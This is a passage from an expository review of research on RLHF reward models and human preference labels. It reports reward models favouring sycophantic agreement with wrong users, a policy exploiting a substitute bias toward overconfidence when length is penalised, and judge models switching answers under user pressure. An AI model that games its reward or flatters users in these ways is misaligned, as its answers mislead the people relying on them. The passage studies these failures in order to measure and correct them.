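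Part of that amplification may come from the researchers counting which response scored higher, not by how much. A Bradley-Terry model whose only input was whether a response had jargon would fit the 54.4% in the data by giving jargon a bonus of ln(0.544/0.456), or 0.18 points. If two responses were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would then score higher every time. A bonus of 0.18 would have only a modest effect on a policy trained with β at 1, but a much larger one if a developer generated many responses and kept the one with the highest score.

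The reward models also chose flattery about as often as people did, but often in different pairs. People chose the flattering response about half the time, so a model whose choices were unrelated to theirs would disagree with them on about 50% of pairs. The reward models disagreed on 40.6%, which is not much better.

Comparing the data with the models can't prove that the imbalances caused the biases, but a further experiment shows that new data can change the biases. The researchers added comparisons in which a good response beat a worse one that they had made longer, vaguer and so on. After training on these, average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement about lists and flattery rose by about 4 or 5 points. The reward models had been choosing responses with these features no more often than people did,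 and the new data made them choose such responses too rarely.

### Biases that reversed and biases that remain

Something similar has happened with length across the field. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models, including one at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. For each school math problem, it compared an incorrect solution with two correct ones, one of similar length (about 170 to 180 words) and one of about 480 words. A model that scores solutions by correctness should prefer the correct solution equally often in both comparisons.

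None of the five did. An older model picked the correct solution far more often when it was wordy, but could hardly tell correct from incorrect when the lengths were similar. Several newer models favored short solutions, sometimes scoring a short wrong one above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. A length penalty is as much a surface proxy as a length bonus, because neither depends on whether the extra words are useful.

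All five models also favored confident wording. When the researchers put a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher more often than not, although a hedged mistake does less harm.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the model then gave its highest score to that answer. Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%.

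| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |

Scores also correlated slightly with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. This fits the finding that PRISM reward models had learned which language model wrote each response.

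### Removing one direction

Some of these biases have a simple remedy. Let h be the list of numbers that represents a response inside a reward model, and w the weights that turn it into a score. Fein and colleagues averaged h over responses with a feature, such as hedging, and over responses without it. The difference between the averages is a direction, p, which they scaled to have a length of 1. They then removed from h everything that lay along p. Since the score is a weighted sum, the effect is

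new score = old score − (p·h)(p·w)

Here p·h measures how much of the feature the response has, and p·w measures how much each unit of the feature adds to the score. If p·w is 0.4 and p·h is 2 for a wordy answer and 0.5 for a concise one, the correction subtracts 0.8 points from the wordy answer's score and 0.2 from the concise one's. If p·w is negative, as in a model that penalizes length, the correction adds points.

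This reduced the biases toward length, confident wording and an answer's position in a list, although not in every model. The length correction lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. After the correction for confident wording, the models tended to score the confident version higher when they could identify the answer as right, and the hedged version higher when they couldn't. The models therefore contained some information about correctness that the bias toward confident wording had masked.

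This method didn't fix sycophancy. Whenever the correction made a model agree less with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or caused some other problem. That makes sense because agreement is good only when the user is right. A fixed bonus or penalty for agreeing can't capture this, just as no weighted sum could give higher values to red round and blue square objects than to the other combinations.

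### Reward bias substitution

Removing a bias from the reward model doesn't always remove it from the policy's behavior in a useful way, because the policy can exploit another bias instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, named this problem and produced it in an experiment. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using one of the newer reward models, and subtracted a penalty for length:

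reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three settings of λ. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the largest penalty, 8 points per 100 tokens.

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
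| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. It could encourage overconfidence because it subtracts 0.8 points for a ten-token hedge, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower. But stated confidence rose only slightly while trivia accuracy fell by 15 points, so some of the loss may have come directly from the pressure to be brief.

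Developers usually check a correction by running the reward model on a fixed set of responses, such as a benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated this way can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the benchmark contains the true quality of every response. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the benchmark the same and changes only the policy that training starts from, which changes the outcome.

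Suppose, as a simplified case, that after a length correction a reward model scores confident wrong answers 2 points above everything else. With β at 1, ideal training multiplies the odds of such answers by e², or about 7.4. A policy that wrote them 1% of the time will end up writing them 7% of the time, and a policy that wrote them 30% of the time will end up at 76%. The benchmark may reveal the flaw, but its result is the same for both policies, so it can't show how much harm the flaw will do.

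Published corrections have failed in this way. Lamparth and colleagues retested one from 2025 that estimates the correlation between length and score across all prompts and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, it cut the average size of that correlation from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy's responses compete only with other responses to the same prompt. Among those, all four newer reward models favored shorter responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Lamparth and colleagues also retested a method from Fein and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, and it improved results for four of the five reward models.

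The remedy is to train a policy with the reward model, or at least use the reward model to select among a policy's responses. Developers would then need to measure whether quality improved and whether features they hadn't targeted, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, had changed. They could still miss changes in features they didn't think to measure. Of 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, none reported enough to establish that a correction had removed a bias without shifting optimization pressure to other features.

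### Explicit and implicit reward models

How a reward model computes its score also affects how it handles new wording. The standard reward model is explicit, meaning it scores responses with an added layer. DPO's reward model is implicit, because its rewards are changes in the policy's probabilities. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same preferences and loss.

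They show mathematically why the two generalize differently. Suppose four one-word replies, "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Nope", each start with a probability of 0.25, and an annotator prefers "Yes" to "No". The language model computes each probability by raising e to an internal score and dividing by the total. In the simplest case, where only the last layer changes, training raises the internal score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount. If that amount is 1, the probabilities and implicit rewards become:

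| Reply | Probability after training | Implicit reward (with β at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Sure | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| Nope | 0.20 | −0.24 |
| No | 0.07 | −1.24 |

The implicit model has learned nothing that separates "Sure" from "Nope", and training has made both less likely by making "Yes" more likely. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the whole reply. Since "Sure" and "Yes" mean similar things, their representations should be similar, so training that raises the score of "Yes" should also raise the score of "Sure".

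With longer responses, the implicit model can do worse than chance. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to favor agreement with a statement over disagreement, using four fixed responses of each type. Both kinds then ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, while implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others at the same position, so making one agreeing response more likely can make another less likely.

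The difference was smaller with real preference data, as this table of average accuracy shows.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Similar math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
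| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did better than implicit models with new wording, but they still lost almost 9 points when the researchers reworded or translated the chat responses. They had no general advantage on new subjects. After training on chat, the implicit models were 10 points better at math and code, which the theory doesn't explain. All the language models had at most 8 billion parameters.

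Razin and colleagues also ruled out the popular explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models recognized 99.3% of the correct routes in new pairs but couldn't write any.

### Preferences that survive rewording

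*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against a reliance on surface wording. For each of 2,830 users' questions, a language model wrote one response to meet the user's personal criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy and relevance, but on the personal criteria they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

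The researchers then had another language model reword every response while preserving its meaning. The accuracy of six standard reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points. It should have fallen further if the models had been relying on particular words or phrases. All six were explicit reward models, so the result fits what Razin and colleagues found.

Rewording changes a response's vocabulary and sentence structure, but not necessarily its length or how practical its advice sounds. A reward model that relied on length or practical-sounding advice could still pass this test. The six models' accuracy was only 60–68%, and simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the", reached 61–65%. The classifiers had the advantage of training on part of the benchmark, so this doesn't prove that the reward models used style, but style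 alone could account for most of the reward models' accuracy.

The researchers also left each user's history out of the prompt, so the reward models had no information about what that user wanted. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance results to an overlap between personal criteria and things most people like, such as clear structure and practical suggestions. A language model given the personal criteria chose correctly about 98% of the time. So the stable preferences were for generally good answers and reveal little about whether reward models can adapt to a particular person.

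### Shortcuts in people and in reward models

People take shortcuts too, like the gambler who trusted a rattling slot machine. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose lists about as often as the reward models did. If annotators take shortcuts when they label data, a reward model can learn those shortcuts by predicting their choices accurately. A simple feature can also be part of what people value rather than a surface proxy for it. A list's structure, for example, may make a response easier to read.

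People and reward models differed most sharply when researchers separated a feature, such as jargon, from what usually comes with it. The models match many of people's choices on ordinary pairs of responses, but they compute a different function, and the difference shows in unusual pairs.

The evidence suggests that a reward model's score combines some information about quality with bonuses and penalties that apply whether or not they make sense for the task. Reward models don't seem to contain only proxies, because removing the direction for hedging revealed sensitivity to whether an answer was right, and explicit models recognized agreement in words they had never trained on. The largest standard reward model in these experiments had 27 billion parameters, and the mixture may differ in larger systems.

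Researchers could measure the mixture more directly by having people and reward models judge the same short and long answers under different instructions, such as "explain in detail" and "one sentence only". People should prefer the long answer under the first instruction and the short one under the second. Researchers could then measure how far the gap between a reward model's two scores shifts in the same direction. A larger shift would mean that more of the model's response to length depends on what the user asked for.

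## What preference labels record

A typical preference label records that one person chose response A over response B on one occasion. A reward model can learn about human valuation only from such labels and from what its underlying language model already contains. What it can learn from a label depends on why the person chose A.

An annotator who picks response A over response B may have a stable preference that would lead her to choose A again tomorrow. The Bradley-Terry model assumes something close to this, with fixed values for both responses and some random error in the choice. People can also disagree, each with a stable preference. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decisions to describe two other possibilities. A constructed preference is one that a person forms during the task from whatever considerations come to mind,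 so a different wording can produce a different answer. People make different choices about the same treatment when it is described as having a 90% survival rate than when it is described as having a 10% mortality rate. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion, given perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

### Four explanations for the same labels

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two responses and 60 of them choose A. The table gives four possible explanations for this split and how often annotators would repeat their choice under each.

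| Explanation | Same choice, same question | Same choice, other wording |
|---|---|---|
| Random error: everyone prefers A but picks B by mistake 40% of the time | 52% | 52% |
| Disagreement: 60 people always prefer A and 40 always prefer B | 100% | 100% |
| Non-attitudes: 20 people always prefer A and 80 guess | 60% | 60% |
| Constructed preferences: everyone picks A if the question stresses detail, as it did for 60 people, and B if it stresses brevity | 100% | 0% |

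A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels gives A a score ln(60/40), or about 0.41, higher than B's in all four cases. Repeating the question to the same people reveals disagreement, and rewording it reveals constructed preferences. Random error and non-attitudes are harder to tell apart, because distinguishing someone who leans toward A from someone who guesses takes many repetitions.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. More labels will average out random error, but they won't help if people have no opinion. If people disagree, a developer might train a reward model that takes the user into account. If the wording determines the answer, the developer has to decide which question to ask.

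Even stable answers can mislead when people understand the question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found a pattern like this in ratings of how similar two responses were. Individuals gave stable ratings when they saw a pair again later in reverse order, but they agreed only modestly with each other (0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

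### Asking the same person twice

Few preference datasets repeat a question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to judge 75 pairs of responses again. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called it "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few pairs the difference could be chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", so not every change was a reversal.

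If we ignore ties, someone who picks one of two responses 80% of the time would match her earlier choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even a reward model that represented her preferences perfectly could predict only 80% of her labels on such pairs.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repetitions in PRISM's 100-point ratings. Among 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person, they found 136 with scores at least 15 points apart. Only 65 of those pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the person may have preferred one response to the other.

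Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and language model. Scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One of the 14 was a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive. Of the remaining five pairs, four looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a response that only repeated the prompt, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

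The researchers classified the cases partly by whether they thought anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every case involving greetings and other small talk as a non-attitude. Because they selected the 44 cases for their differing scores, the cases also can't show how common such differences are.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports much smaller differences in 44 cases, selected without regard to the scores, in which one person rated identical responses to the same prompt. The median difference was 1 point and the mean was 5.8. But most of these responses appeared together, so participants could see that they were the same. Some of the pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues studied may also have appeared together, because PRISM shows two responses from the same model after the first turn of a conversation.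 Neither analysis is therefore a good test of whether preferences last.

Scores varied more between different people. When at least two people rated the same response to the same prompt, the highest and lowest scores differed by 35 points on average. Some of this difference must come from how people use the scale, since eight people gave "Hello! How can I assist you today?" scores from 21 to 100, and they probably didn't disagree that much about a greeting.

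### Wording and judgments of harm

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a dataset with more contested judgments, described in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so they compared ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. In the three pairs they considered equivalent in meaning, a person's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, but people rated it more than 15 points lower than the other prompt 8% of the time.

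The largest effect came from two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first 100 and the second 0. The average rating also fell, from 80 to 65, so collecting more labels for either wording would not remove the difference. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and people could reasonably disagree. The second request, for example, mentioned maximizing power output, which may sound more like ordinary engineering.

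A dataset can be very reliable even if the wording influenced everyone's labels. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studied preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and compared the results. The halves agreed almost perfectly, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975, so random errors had averaged out. This comparison could not detect a wording that influenced everyone, because it would have affected both halves equally.

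Ghafouri and colleagues also divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. They called people with high ratios inconsistent. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent half would make the dataset stricter.

Li and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority classification of 18.6% of prompts between harmful and harmless, in a simulation where five annotators vote on each prompt. According to their appendix, 17 of the 150 prompts flipped when only consistent annotators voted, and 11 flipped when only inconsistent ones did. Together these make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to count both. Removing inconsistent annotators flipped only the first 17, or 11%. The study also deliberately included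 many borderline prompts, which are the easiest to flip.

More seriously, the ratio doesn't measure whether people would repeat their ratings. Suppose one person rates every prompt about child harm 90 and every prompt about money 30. Another rates severe prompts 90 and mild ones 30, whatever the theme. Each might repeat their ratings exactly next week. But the first has a ratio of 0, and the second has a ratio of about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The people they removed may have paid more attention to severity than to theme. The simulation shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the excluded ones had no real opinions.

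Some of the variation in PluriHarms's harm ratings is real disagreement between raters. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings and people with more education gave lower ones. Such traits and their combinations explained only about 7% of the variation, but models adapted to individual raters predicted their judgments significantly better.

Ghafouri and colleagues mainly question the reliability of preference labels for ambiguous or value-laden judgments. They expect that people usually have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They say nobody has tested whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

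### Choice blindness

Developers might try to check labels by asking annotators to explain them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people would notice if they were shown the wrong response when asked to explain a choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset. After half of their choices, a new page showed the response they had chosen and asked why it was better. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

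Participants objected to only 18 of 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, or at least unmentioned. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment with photographs of faces, people missed 87% of swaps. One of Wu's participants chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the other response, which said Lucifer was a planet.

The other explanations suggest that people had not simply forgotten or abandoned their preferences:

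| Participant's explanation | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected to the swap | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fit the original choice | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fit the swapped response | 21% |
| Too vague to tell | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth clearly defended the response they had rejected. More than a third gave reasons that fit their real choice, perhaps because they remembered it and didn't read the new page closely.

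The result suggests that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that a label records what the annotator preferred. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the software made each swap after the participant had chosen, and a person can choose for good reasons and then forget which text she picked. Wu never asked participants to make the same choice again, so we can't tell how many labels would change. The experiment also used language models to classify the explanations, and ordinary annotators often see both responses throughout and don't have to explain their choices.

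Wu also tested 15 language models as judges. Nine almost never accepted a false account of their choice when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. Without that reasoning, one of the nine, DeepSeek-R1, accepted false accounts 52% of the time, up from 1.5%, though six models still detected nearly all of them. Social pressure was more effective. When a user said the other response was much better, the median model switched its choice 91% of the time.

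### Why accuracy hides bad labels

To find out how much harm wrong labels do, Wu randomly reversed some of the 160,800 labels in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. The first three columns of the table give a worked example in which people choose the better of two responses 90% of the time. The last column shows how much the accuracy of Wu's smaller model fell on test pairs with their original labels.

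| Labels reversed | Labels that favor the better response | Fitted score gap | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | — |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. As long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, the better response still wins most comparisons, so a model with enough data can rank the two correctly. But the gap between their scores shrinks. In Wu's experiment, the smaller model's average gap halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at about 33%.

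A smaller gap has a weaker effect on the policy. If the gap falls from 2.20 to 0.66 with β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the better response by only 1.9 instead of 9. A developer who noticed the problem could compensate by giving the scores more weight, but that wouldn't fix a growing reliance on surface proxies. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

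Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the choices were no better than random, although the reward model's scores for them kept rising as it had more responses to choose from. Wu judged quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, not with human raters. Damage this severe would also have shown up in the reward model's accuracy, so the damage that accuracy misses occurs when fewer labels are wrong.

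Non-attitudes would do less harm than the same number of reversed labels, because a guess is right half the time. If annotators guess on 20% of their choices, the effect is the same as reversing 10% of labels. To halve the score gap in Wu's smaller model, about a third of the labels would have to be guesses, on top of any errors already in the dataset.

Errors on close pairs may be worse than errors on pairs with large score gaps. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the pairs with the largest gaps. But reversing every close pair is a harsher test than using labels from undecided annotators, who would get only about half of those pairs wrong.

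### Influencing annotators

If the way developers ask for preferences affects the answers, they could ask in a way that produces labels suited to their reward model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a simple driving game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, but gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short clips of the vehicle's path.

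The researchers wanted people to follow one of two rules. The first is to prefer the clip that earns more points. The second is to prefer the clip with better decisions, measured by how little each move reduces the best total the vehicle can still reach. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that collect two coins, for a total of −1, and another shows three moves straight toward the destination, for a total of −3. The first rule favors the clip with the coins, while the second favors the direct route if the detour loses more points than the coins add.

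They tried three ways to influence people:

| Intervention | People per group | Toward points earned | Toward better decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying each clip's value under the rule | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training people to apply the rule | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Changing the question | 9 | Significant but small | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to encourage one rule significantly shifted people toward another. Training people in one game and testing them in another worked for the rule based on points earned but not for the rule based on better decisions, possibly because the second rule was tiring to learn.

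The interventions usually produced reward functions that led to better play under the true rules. The exception was training people to count points within the same game. Their choices then followed that rule more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed poorly. Labels can therefore fit a model's assumptions better without being more useful.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that they changed only how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying values. This is plausible in their game, where they had taught everyone the values and could check the learned reward function against them. Wu cites the same experiments as evidence that small changes in wording and display shift people's preferences. Someone with no settled opinion about a chatbot's response may have no underlying value that could stay the same while their stated preference changes.

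For text, the dispute is hard to resolve because developers have no scoring rules to check against. A reward model might predict trained annotators' labels more accurately only because the annotators have learned to apply the same rule. The labels would then be more consistent, but this wouldn't show that they measure what people value.

Economists also influence people's answers by explaining the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction. But the auction gives bidders a reason to be honest, while annotators are rarely affected by which response they choose. A better test would be whether answers to the new question predict something outside the labeling task, such as which response people later use. The experiments show that developers can influence labels, but until someone runs that test on text, we won't know whether doing so measures people's values more accurately.

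### What the winner leaves out

Even when an annotator's choice is stable and honest, a dataset that stores only the winner loses information about it, such as the other options the annotator saw. In PRISM's opening turns, people scored up to four responses together. If they judged each response relative to the others, the same answer could get an 80 beside three poor responses and a 55 beside an excellent one. Once a developer splits these scores into pairs, each pair no longer shows which other responses the annotator saw.

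The order of the options can also affect which one people choose. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Developers usually shuffle responses so that neither benefits on average, but this only turns the bias into noise. If people make 20% of their choices by position alone, shuffling has the same effect as reversing 10% of the labels. If the dataset recorded the order, developers could estimate the bias and correct for it.

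A preference label also doesn't record the annotator's reference point, meaning what she expected. The label is the same whether both responses delighted her or both disappointed her. PRISM's scale, which ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect", records some of this difference, but not her expectations. Its survey asked participants how familiar they were with language models, which gives a rough clue. About 28% were very familiar and 10% were not familiar at all, and these two groups may have expected quite different things from the same prompt.

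Preference labels can also lose the strength of a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 retained judgments were ties. A form that required a winner would have recorded each tie the same way as a strong preference. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows how this can exaggerate disagreement. In 63% of the cases where two of its five annotators gave different answers, one chose a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well.

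Some datasets keep more information about people's preferences. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 judgments for each of 500 pairs, recorded whether each preference was strong or weak, and also had people rate responses individually. This took 31,250 judgments for 50 prompts, so collecting this much detail limits how many comparisons developers can cover.

Saving which responses were shown and in what order would take almost no work, since the annotation software already has this information. Recording how strongly an annotator prefers the winner takes one more click. The reference point is the hardest to capture, because someone would have to ask annotators what they expected or infer it from the responses they had already seen. Developers would also need to use this information in training, for example by estimating the effect of position separately and leaving it out of the score.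 A reward model trained on labels that record only the winner can learn which responses tend to be chosen under the labeling conditions, but not how those conditions affected the choices.

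## Should a reward model copy human valuation?

A reward model that predicted every preference label perfectly would also reproduce the effects of question wording and answer order. Whether developers should want that depends on whether a reward model ought to copy human valuation at all. The argument for copying is short:

1. Reward models should capture human values.
2. Human valuation depends on context.
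3. So reward models' scores should depend on context in the same way.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because values and valuation differ. A person's values are what she cares about, such as her health or her children. Valuation is the process that assigns a worth to one option on one occasion, and it can serve her values well or badly. A reward model could capture what she cares about without copying every step of her valuation.

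"Context" is also ambiguous. Most experiments that show context effects varied the other options on offer or the rewards people had recently received. But value also depends on a person's situation, goals and internal state (Rouse, Lupkin and McGinty, 2025, *Using economic value signals from primate prefrontal cortex in neuro-engineering applications*). For example, it isn't a distortion that a sandwich is worth more to someone who is hungry.

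### Do preferences capture values?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should meet standards that suit their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good doctor, for example, doesn't prescribe antibiotics for a cold just because the patient would like some. Most developers instead try to capture values by predicting preferences. The paper argues that this is the wrong target because people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a preference may not hold in a different situation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would learn rewards from preferences only for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against each other.

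If they are right, predicting how people value responses isn't enough to capture human values, and the argument for copying is much weaker. But changing the target doesn't remove context effects. Someone still has to judge whether a response meets the standard, and a grader who has just read three terrible answers may be too generous to the fourth. The people affected may also disagree about the standards.

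A less drastic view is that people's values follow from one another through reasons. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a scorpion in the bedroom. Nearly everyone would object to one, though few people have ever had the chance to show it. Others can still predict the objection, because they know that people value their health and that scorpions threaten it. In simplified form, the proposed rule is:

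value of an outcome = its intrinsic value + the difference it makes to other outcomes the person values

Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to someone, and a vaccine lowers her chance of getting it from 20% to 8%. If she doesn't value being vaccinated for its own sake, the vaccine is worth 0.12 × 100, or 12. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing.

This rule also suggests that a reward model should take context into account only when it changes how an option would affect the things a person cares about. When valuing the vaccine, the model should consider her immunity but ignore a second, useless vaccine on the shelf.

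Some preferences, such as liking or disliking puns, may have no deeper reason behind them. Others rest on false beliefs. Someone might value smoking only because she thinks it is harmless. As de Font-Reaulx points out, an AI that understood this would still have to choose between what she wants now and what she would want if she knew the risks.

### Choices people would take back

Efficient coding explains why a brain might rescale values, since its neurons can fire only within a limited range. A reward model doesn't need to rescale for this reason, because a computer can store 0.0001 and 500,000 in the same number format. If the brain rescales values only because of this limit, a reward model that copied it would get the drawbacks of rescaling without the benefit.

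Human valuation sometimes leads people to make choices they would probably take back. In one of Molinaro and Collins's datasets, people often chose a symbol worth 0.75 points on average over one worth 2.5. They were trying to earn points, so most of them would presumably switch if someone showed them the averages. A reward model that copied their choices would favor the symbol that earned them fewer points.

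In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) similarly warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce human weaknesses along with strengths. They recommend copying selected abilities instead, such as robust perception and cooperation.

The objection is weaker if context effects are part of what people value. In Molinaro and Collins's account, people get real satisfaction from picking the best option available. But only the person who makes the choice feels it. A chatbot user usually sees one response, so she gets no satisfaction from its being better than seven drafts she never saw.

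It can also be hard to establish which judgments someone would take back. Some people in Wu's experiment defended responses they had rejected, so their second thoughts may depend on how they are asked. Judge models can also defend responses they rejected. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 false accounts of its earlier choice, but in one case where its preference had been weak, it praised a response it had just called unhelpful and repetitive.

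### Context people would keep

A reward model that ignored all context would score some responses wrongly. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract may be about to sign it or preparing to teach a class about it, and each purpose calls for a different summary. The practical question is whether reward models respond to the parts of the context that matter.

Some developers add a user's earlier choices to the prompt so that the reward model can adapt to her. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether such models learn from those choices. They swapped the labels on the earlier pairs of responses, so that the ones the user had chosen were marked as rejected. This described someone with the opposite tastes, yet on average 85.95% of the models' previously correct predictions stayed the same. The models did use the history, since including it raised one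 model's training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before.

Too much context can also make reward models less accurate. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave reward models and judge models a profile of a user and asked them to pick the response she would prefer. A full profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about the style she liked. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but more than 99% of the time with only the relevant statements. The higher figure is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 had judged perfectly with the relevant statements. Still, the same models did much worse when they had to find those statements themselves.

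Language models can also respond to context as people do while weighing the options differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) asked 12 language models to choose between standard and premium versions of products such as jam. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the prompt suggested a treat as when it suggested a practical purchase.

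According to the theory the researchers tested, this happens in people because thinking of a purchase as a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. Among the ten models whose sensitivity the researchers could measure, only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both changes. The study compared the models with the theory and earlier findings, not with new human participants, but it suggests that a reward model could match how people's choices shift with context and still compute a different function.

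The details changed in the prompts also varied in relevance. A buyer who wants an upgrade has different needs from one making a routine replacement. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account shouldn't matter much, since she would keep any unspent balance either way, but the gift card raised the rate of premium choices by 36%. Similar changes can affect people, though a reward model would have little reason to copy that effect.

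### Three hard cases

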